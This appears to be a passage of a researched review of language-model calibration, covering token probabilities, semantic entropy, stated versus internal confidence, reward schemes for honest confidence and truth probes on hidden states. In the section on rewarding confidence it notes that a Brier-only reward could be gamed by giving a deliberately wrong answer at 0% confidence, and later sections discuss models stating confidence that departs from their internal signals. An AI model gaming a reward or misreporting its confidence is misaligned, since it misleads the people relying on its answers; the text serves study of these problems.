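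- They ask the same question many times, letting the model pick each token at random according to its probabilities, and count how many answers agree. If seven answers out of ten are "Canberra", the confidence is 70%.

None of these uses the model's stated confidence.

Training gives a reason to expect calibrated probabilities for single tokens. Developers train a base model to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that when a model gives a token a 70% probability, that token comes next only 60% of the time. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the average loss is −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. This improvement requires no new facts, so training should produce it. Kalai and colleagues used the same reasoning for a single threshold, and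 here it applies at every level of confidence.

### Base models judging their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models were well calibrated across many subjects, even on TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

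Calibration depended heavily on the question format. The model had to see all the options, each labelled with a letter, so that every answer was a single token. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped sharply, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Evidently, a model can compare options well without being good at judging whether any of them is right.

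Kadavath and colleagues tested that second ability by having the models answer freely and then judge their own answers as true or false. They call the probability a model assigns to "true" P(True). It was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without examples, but became reasonably calibrated with them. Answers that scored above 50% were then right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on short answers.

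Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, possibly because a model's own mistakes are necessarily answers it rates as plausible. Chat training may add another bias. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

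The other self-evaluation measure, P(IK), for "I know", is a prediction made before the model has proposed any answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question, added a small output unit to the model, and trained the whole model to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds. They trained one version on trivia alone and another on four kinds of task, then measured how well each separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't:

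| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The version trained on trivia did better than guessing on every test, but its calibration transferred badly. It gave uniformly low scores on story passages. On the word problems, which neither version had trained on, the trivia version was mostly underconfident and the more broadly trained version was overconfident.

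P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's.

### From tokens to meanings

The same answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of its first token depends largely on phrasing. Lettered options avoid this problem. Good calibration across all tokens is only weak evidence that a model's answers are well calibrated, because it is an average. Suppose a model gives 80% to a large number of tokens. Half are answer words, which are right 70% of the time, and half are punctuation marks, which are right 90% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated across these tokens but overconfident by ten points on the answer words.

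Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration over meanings instead. They sample 50 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing, using another language model where simple text matching won't do. The confidence is the largest group's share of the samples. The model is calibrated if

$$P(\text{the largest group is correct} \mid \text{its share is } p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

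So among questions where 35 of the 50 answers agree, the majority answer should be right 70% of the time.

Nobody trains base models for this, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from next-token training under certain conditions. Their argument has three steps, and only the first has a full proof:

1. A model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of a certain kind would lower its loss. An example is "whenever the top meaning has 70%, scale down all its wordings until it has 60%". This is the earlier argument about tokens, applied to whole answers.
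2. Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unmade. This is an assumption, though a fairly weak one, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible.
3. The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the meaning of its own answer before writing it. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings it has to change its very first token, and for that it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up at Paris. The researchers prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if such estimates were available throughout the answer.

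A model could get many answers wrong and still be well calibrated, because it needs to predict only the answer it will give. Step-by-step reasoning should therefore disturb calibration, since the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and maths questions, with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Model size made no clear difference to calibration, unlike in the multiple-choice results from 2022. When the base models reasoned step by step about maths, they became underconfident. On school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often accounted for only a weak plurality of the samples.

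The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's own answers would be distributed. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model was well calibrated. This agrees with the theory, but there were only 15 cases. The add-ons did poorly in the step-by-step cases and in one case with a very small model, so the correlation adds little to the comparison between direct and step-by-step answers.

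The theory applies only to questions resembling the training text, with answers distributed as they are there. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect TruthfulQA, with its common misconceptions, to be an exception. (The good result on TruthfulQA in 2022 came from showing the model the true answer among the options.)

### What post-training changes

The best-known example of post-training making calibration worse is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, OpenAI compared the probability GPT-4 gave each option with how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but the post-trained model was significantly less so. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions OpenAI tried.

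The training objective better explains the overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 40%, and these probabilities match how often each answer is right. Reinforcement learning then gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "Canberra" with probability $q$, its average reward is 0.6$q$ + 0.4(1 − $q$), which is highest at $q$ = 1. A model that maximizes this reward always answers "Canberra", so its probabilities show 100% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy loss would penalize this heavily, but the reward doesn't.

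A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B by Nakkiran and colleagues supports this explanation. They tested the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and the version fine-tuned only on examples, which still uses cross-entropy loss, were better calibrated. So turning a model into an assistant doesn't have to ruin its calibration.

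*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it in different ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples restored well-calibrated confidence. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but left the AUROC about the same. Because these experiments vary the training method, they are better evidence about the cause than GPT-4's before-and-after comparison, although they used small models.

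### Temperature scaling

The usual repair is *temperature scaling*. Before the softmax, one divides the model's raw scores $z$, called logits, by a number $T$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. For example, if four options have scores of 5, 2, 1 and 0, the top option has a probability of 93% at $T$ = 1 and 61% at $T$ = 2.5. Kadavath and colleagues found that $T$ = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

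Choosing $T$ requires questions with known answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found the temperature with the lowest ECE on 1,000 questions from a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, then applied it to 1,000 others. A temperature chosen on trivia may not suit questions about medicine or law. Even within maths, the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested with step-by-step reasoning were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems. Raising the temperature would reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence.

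Temperature scaling also leaves the model's top choice unchanged, so it corrects no false answers. It does little to separate right answers from wrong ones either. Kumaran and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking of confidence values, and therefore the AUROC. That is exactly true only for questions with two options. With more options the ranking can change, but not in a way that favours right answers. For example, a model might give 75% to one option and split the rest evenly among three others, then on a two-option question give 73% to one option and 27% to the other. At $T$ = 2.5 the top confidences become 45% and 60%, so their order reverses.

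*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its output probabilities, even after temperature scaling. The calibration of output probabilities also varies widely between models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

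Few figures show whether output probabilities match accuracy for the frontier models of 2026. The often-quoted calibration errors come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In February 2026 they were 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (46% accuracy), 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 (34% accuracy) and 49% for GPT-5 Pro (32% accuracy). These errors are very large, but Scale Labs computes them from the confidence each model states, so they don't show whether the underlying probabilities are calibrated. Accuracy has since risen. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%, but its figures don't include calibration.

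### Semantic entropy

Agreement among samples can be useful even when it isn't calibrated, because a user may only want to know which answers to distrust. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a score for this purpose. It works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, given the question. The researchers had GPT-3.5 judge this.
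3. Find each group's probability $p_i$, either by adding up the probabilities of the answers in it or simply by counting them, and compute the entropy:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If six of ten answers about the capital of Australia mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, counting gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The −p ln p terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, so the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. Without the grouping step, ten different ways of saying "Canberra" would also score 2.30, although the model is unsure only about the wording.

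Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If six of ten answers are Canberra, the entropy is 0.67 when the other four are all Sydney and 1.23 when the other four all differ, though Canberra's share is 60% in both cases. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, so the entropy of its answers is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible for three samples.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on five sets of questions with six chat models. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's final hidden state. All six models had gone through post-training, so disagreement can still rank answers in the kind of model whose probabilities tend to be miscalibrated. But the score is not a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold for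 flagging an answer. The score also depends on how answers are grouped. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

Rewording the question can also expose disagreement. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) gave small open models sets of statements that differed only in the answer, such as the country where someone died, and turned the statements' probabilities into a confidence. With one wording, most models were overconfident. The researchers then averaged over five wordings, counting zero for any wording that favoured a different answer. If three of the five favour Afghanistan at 90% each, the confidence is 54%. Averaging reduced the calibration error of Gemma 3 12B from 0.193 to 0.053. It also helped base models, reducing the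 error of OPT-6.7B from 0.154 to 0.024. OPT's high error with one wording is consistent with the finding that base models are calibrated, because scoring a fixed list of statements is different from letting a model answer freely.

Much stronger models are still inconsistent across similar questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so the result is weaker evidence about factual recall.

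Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times, ten answers of "Sydney" score 0, as do ten answers of "Canberra". Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations, and they exclude misconceptions learned from the training data. They take the method's success as a sign that confabulations were a major share of errors in the models they tested. That share could shrink if post-training pushes a model from saying "Sydney" 60% of the time to saying it every time. The answer would be no more accurate, but the samples would no longer disagree, so semantic entropy would miss the error no matter how many were drawn.

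## Whether stated confidence reflects the model's internal estimate

Most people who use a chat assistant never see its output probabilities and don't ask the same question repeatedly, so its stated confidence is the only measure they have. To measure stated confidence, researchers usually have the model answer a question and then rate how likely the answer is to be correct, with a percentage or a phrase such as "Likely".

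Small models' stated confidence reflects their internal estimates very poorly. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Gemma gave near-maximum confidence ratings to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right, and the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters typically give near-maximum ratings more than 90% of the time, citing *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which tested seven such models. Yet Gemma's hidden states contained far more information than its ratings about which answers were right. A probe on a middle layer, at the last token of the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.837.

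Kumaran and colleagues tested four larger models on 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, none of which they had used to choose the temperature. They showed each model its own answer, and the model chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and rescaled | ECE, probabilities | ECE, probabilities rescaled | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probabilities rescaled |
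|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Without rescaling, output probabilities were less well calibrated than stated confidence in three of the four models. The researchers then rescaled the probabilities but not stated confidence, so it is unfair to compare the resulting ECE of 0.03–0.11 for probabilities with 0.16–0.27 for stated confidence. Stated confidence is just as easy to rescale. If answers rated "Almost certain" are right 65% of the time on a separate set of questions, one can read the phrase as 65%. This kind of correction removed nearly all the calibration error.

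In every model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, as measured by AUROC. Rescaling doesn't fix this. GPT-4o's rescaled ratings had an ECE of 0.001 but an AUROC of only 0.546, which is close to the result of giving every answer the same confidence, set to the model's average accuracy.

### When the model computes its rating

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might do so earlier and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested both possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B answering trivia questions. The model's confidence ratings on these questions were fairly good (ECE 0.12, AUROC 0.71).

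The prompt contained a question, the model's answer and a line break, then instructions to rate the answer, and finally "Confidence:". A token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow it. If that state nevertheless affects the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before the request. The researchers intervened on it in four ways:

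- They steered it, using the difference between the average hidden states for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. This raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35.
- They replaced the tokens of the answer with averages, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. Patching the original state back in at the line break, in a single layer, restored part of the rating.
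- They ablated it by substituting an average state, which partly disrupted the rating.
- They swapped in the state from a different question. A state from a low-confidence question lowered a high rating, and the reverse swap raised a low one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the line break doesn't just store the content of the answer.

The same interventions on the very next token had essentially no effect.

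To find out how the information travels, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, twelve layers at a time, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to an irrelevant token changed about 10% of ratings. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed no more ratings than that, but blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect came six to eight layers earlier. Attention therefore appears to carry information about confidence from the answer to the line break, and later from there to the colon.

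This route is probably not the only one, because about four in five ratings stayed the same when it was blocked. With the original prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because information could still travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Their causal tests show that it contributes, but effects of this size make it harder to establish that it is dominant.

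Kumaran and colleagues also found that the hidden state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Intervening just before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token, didn't change the rating. They conclude that the model evaluates how well its finished answer fits the question. This evaluation may use more information than the token probabilities, but stated confidence was slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

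Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model, also stored this information at the line break. In Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect, apparently because tokens in the written reasoning stored it too.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, suggest that a model that evaluates its answers may still rate them badly because it doesn't use the information it holds about its accuracy when it writes the rating. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

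The researchers had each model attempt every question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct attempts from the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted stated confidence. Each probe defines a direction in the hidden state, and the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

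Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so this result shows only that the directions are about as unrelated as chance would make them. Miao and Ungar's removal test is stronger evidence. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explained variance. Removing ten directions that predicted stated confidence left the accuracy probe with 72–96% of its own.

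The relationship also depends on the prompt and the method for finding the directions. Miao and Ungar computed a second pair of directions by subtracting average hidden states, as in steering. When they prompted the model only for a confidence rating, the pair's cosine similarity rose to 0.26. When they prompted it for a rating and a solution, the similarity fell to −0.63, meaning the directions pointed partly opposite ways. They call this "reasoning contamination" because they think solving a problem interferes with judging the chance of success. But their combined prompt requests the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to produce the effect.

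Miao and Ungar then used steering to make the stated confidence match the accuracy probe:

1. The probe estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly.
2. A curve fitted on other questions gives the steering strength that produces that rating on average.
3. The model rates its confidence while the researchers steer it with that strength. It solves the problem in a separate run without steering.

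On competition maths problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, whereas the paper's text gives a range of 4 to 7.

The improvement confirms that the hidden states contain usable information about accuracy and that steering can change the rating. It doesn't show that steering repaired a faulty connection inside the model, because the probe supplied the right number, which the researchers could have shown to the user directly.

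It is also unclear exactly what the steering direction represents. Miao and Ungar added different instructions to get high and low ratings for the same question. One instruction told the model to keep its confidence below 20 for most problems, so the direction may partly encode an instruction to be cautious. The direction still works to some extent after post-training. A direction taken from the base Llama model moved the instruction-tuned version's average rating from 88% down to 11% or up to 96%.

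### Parts of the network that inflate confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce high confidence ratings for wrong answers in two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, each with 3 billion parameters. They measured the tendency towards high ratings by subtracting the model's average score for low numbers, such as 10 and 20, from its average score for high numbers, such as 85 and 90.

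They then took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, changing nothing else. Sometimes the rating rose, as one would hope, and sometimes it fell sharply. They searched for the responsible components using only the cases where it fell, so the components they found distinguish wrong answers that the model rated highly from correct answers that it rated lower. These components might respond to how plausible or familiar an answer is to the model rather than to whether it is false.

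The search estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. Of more than half a million connections in each model, the researchers selected the top 3,000, under 0.6%. Removing these eliminated 74–79% of the tendency towards high ratings on the two datasets for which they report this test.

The role of attention differed between the two models. In Qwen, the most important components were nearly all feed-forward layers in the last third of the network. In Llama, one attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect, followed by a feed-forward layer and another head. Attention can therefore contribute to inflated confidence, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause in every model.

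Intervening on the top ten components greatly reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111, and replacing the components' outputs with averages reduced Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. But the interventions used the same reference values for every question, so they may mostly have lowered all the confidence ratings together. Llama's Brier score supports this. It levelled off at about 0.16 under the stronger interventions, the same score a model that is right 20% of the time would get by always stating 20% confidence. With milder steering it was 0.146, which suggests that some useful differences between ratings remained.

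### Whether confidence affects the decision to abstain

A model that is bad at rating its answers could still use an internal estimate to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues examined this first in GPT-4o, which answered 63.7% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its probabilities from the first round helped predict which ones. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its rescaled probability had been about 77%. Question difficulty, topic and the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia were much weaker predictors. But the abstentions weren't very well chosen, since accuracy on the remaining questions rose only to 69.1%.

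To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. They built the steering direction from 25 questions with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, all of which the model had answered correctly. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

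Steering the hidden state along this direction clearly changes how often the model abstains, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence alone. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, so the direction may partly encode a preference for the abstention option. However, the two groups differed more in the probability of the best answer (0.64 for high confidence, 0.29 for low) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 and 0.27). The researchers also attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. This is weak evidence about the mechanism, because such a shift is almost the same thing as abstaining less.

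In another experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, from 0 to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow the rule exactly. When GPT-4o's rescaled probability was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tested 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% threshold.

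Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. This is surprising because stated confidence was less accurate than the probabilities. The two correlated at only 0.32–0.43, so they seem to reflect partly different information.

Gemma's hidden states offered little sign that it knew more about its accuracy than it showed. A probe at the last token before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it found didn't help predict abstention once the researchers accounted for both kinds of confidence. This contrasts with the informative probes of Cacioli and of Miao and Ungar. The models, questions and positions in the text all differed, so the size of the gap between internal and stated confidence probably does too. (How models recognise familiar names, and how this affects refusals, is a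 separate mechanism.)

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state better confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards right answers equally, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty based on the Brier score:

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

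$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and reduces the expected reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90% and 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 40% chance has an expected reward of at most 0.16.

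Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. A logarithmic penalty would have a similar problem even with the point for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

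The reward depends on how well the model's stated confidence matches the correctness of its answers, not on whether it matches the model's internal estimate, so it trains calibration. It trains the model to report its internal estimate honestly only to the extent that the estimate is accurate.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared the resulting model with one trained in the ordinary way, which rewards only correctness.

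| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and improved the AUROC, so the model wasn't just giving every answer the same well-chosen confidence level. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained for calibration had an ECE of 0.09 even without such reasoning. On other tasks, though, its ECE was still high at 0.21, and it sometimes gave contradictory answers confidence ratings that added up to more than 100%.

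Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward written differently, with $2q - q^2$ for right answers and $-q^2$ for wrong ones. The ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly. In the hidden state where the model writes its rating, training left the overall structure largely intact but changed how the late layers turned it into a number. Before training, the model gave high ratings to both right and wrong answers, whereas afterwards it gave many wrong answers low ratings. They interpret this as sharpening a signal that already existed, which fits the probe results, although comparing hidden states before and after training doesn't establish what caused the improvement.

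### Why low confidence is hard to learn

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more likely, so it can train a model to state low confidence only if the model already does so occasionally. When Wang and colleagues sampled maths answers from Qwen3-8B and two other open models, fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong.

They show that the push towards any particular confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it:

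$$\text{push towards value } i = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating value $i$, $u_i$ is the average reward for doing so, and $J$ is the average reward over all values. If a model says "30%" once in a hundred answers, the training signal towards that value is only a hundredth of $u_i - J$, even when 30% is right.

The effect was visible after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The training still had some benefit. The AUROC didn't rise during the training run, but it was 0.82 on the mathematical test sets, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

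Wang and colleagues address this by fine-tuning the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 60% of the answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one, so the average target is still 60%. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right. This preparation lowered the ECE after reinforcement learning from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks. It raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on other tasks.

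Cacioli ran into the same difficulty with fine-tuning alone. He sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence according to how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following his preregistered plan, he trained only on questions where the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The experiment failed by the plan's rules. The trained model stated near-maximum confidence in 98.4% of its answers, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

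Cacioli then made another, unplanned attempt with all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control model trained on shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. The model had learned to state either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. These ratings were much more informative than before but still too extreme, since 22.3% of the answers rated at 5% were right, and 77.1% of those rated at 95%.

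## Signals of truth and falsehood in hidden states

The probes trained by Cacioli and by Miao and Ungar predicted whether a model's answers would be right. Hidden states might also contain a more general signal of whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it. If so, a model could write a false statement even though its hidden states distinguished that statement from a true one. Researchers have predicted truth from hidden states with some success since 2022, but they disagree about whether their probes detect truth itself or something that usually accompanies it.

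### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements they know to be true or false and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token. A linear probe turns this list of numbers into a probability:

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training the probe adjusts the direction $\theta$ and the number $b$, but not the model, until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones get probabilities near 0. If hidden states had only two numbers, a probe with $\theta$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = 0 would give the state (1.5, 1) a score of 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%. A simpler method sets $\theta$, without fitting, to the average hidden state of the true statements minus that of the false ones.

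Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics and made most of the false ones by swapping in another item's property, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2 7B. For OPT, accuracy ranged from 61% on animals to 81% on cities. Asking OPT directly whether the statements were true, with solved examples in the prompt, gave 54% accuracy.

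Azaria and Mitchell expected a model's hidden states to carry a signal of whether a statement is true, because that signal helps the model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, the next sentence is more likely to mention a misconception. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced this signal in a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and later learned to separate true from false along a direction in its hidden states, which improved its predictions. This explains why a model would encode the truth of a statement it has just read or written, but gives no reason to expect the model to check that signal before making the statement.

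### Contrast-consistent search

These probes need someone to label the statements. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would work without labels. Their *contrast-consistent search* (CCS) answers each yes–no question both ways, which gives a "Yes" version $x^+$ and a "No" version $x^-$. It then looks for a probe $p$ whose two probabilities fit together as they should if one version is true and the other false:

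$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\bigl[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\bigr]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2\Bigr)$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, all from the second term, and one that always outputs 0 has a loss of 1, all from the first.

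A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would have a loss of zero. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues first subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version's hidden state, and do the same for the "No" versions.

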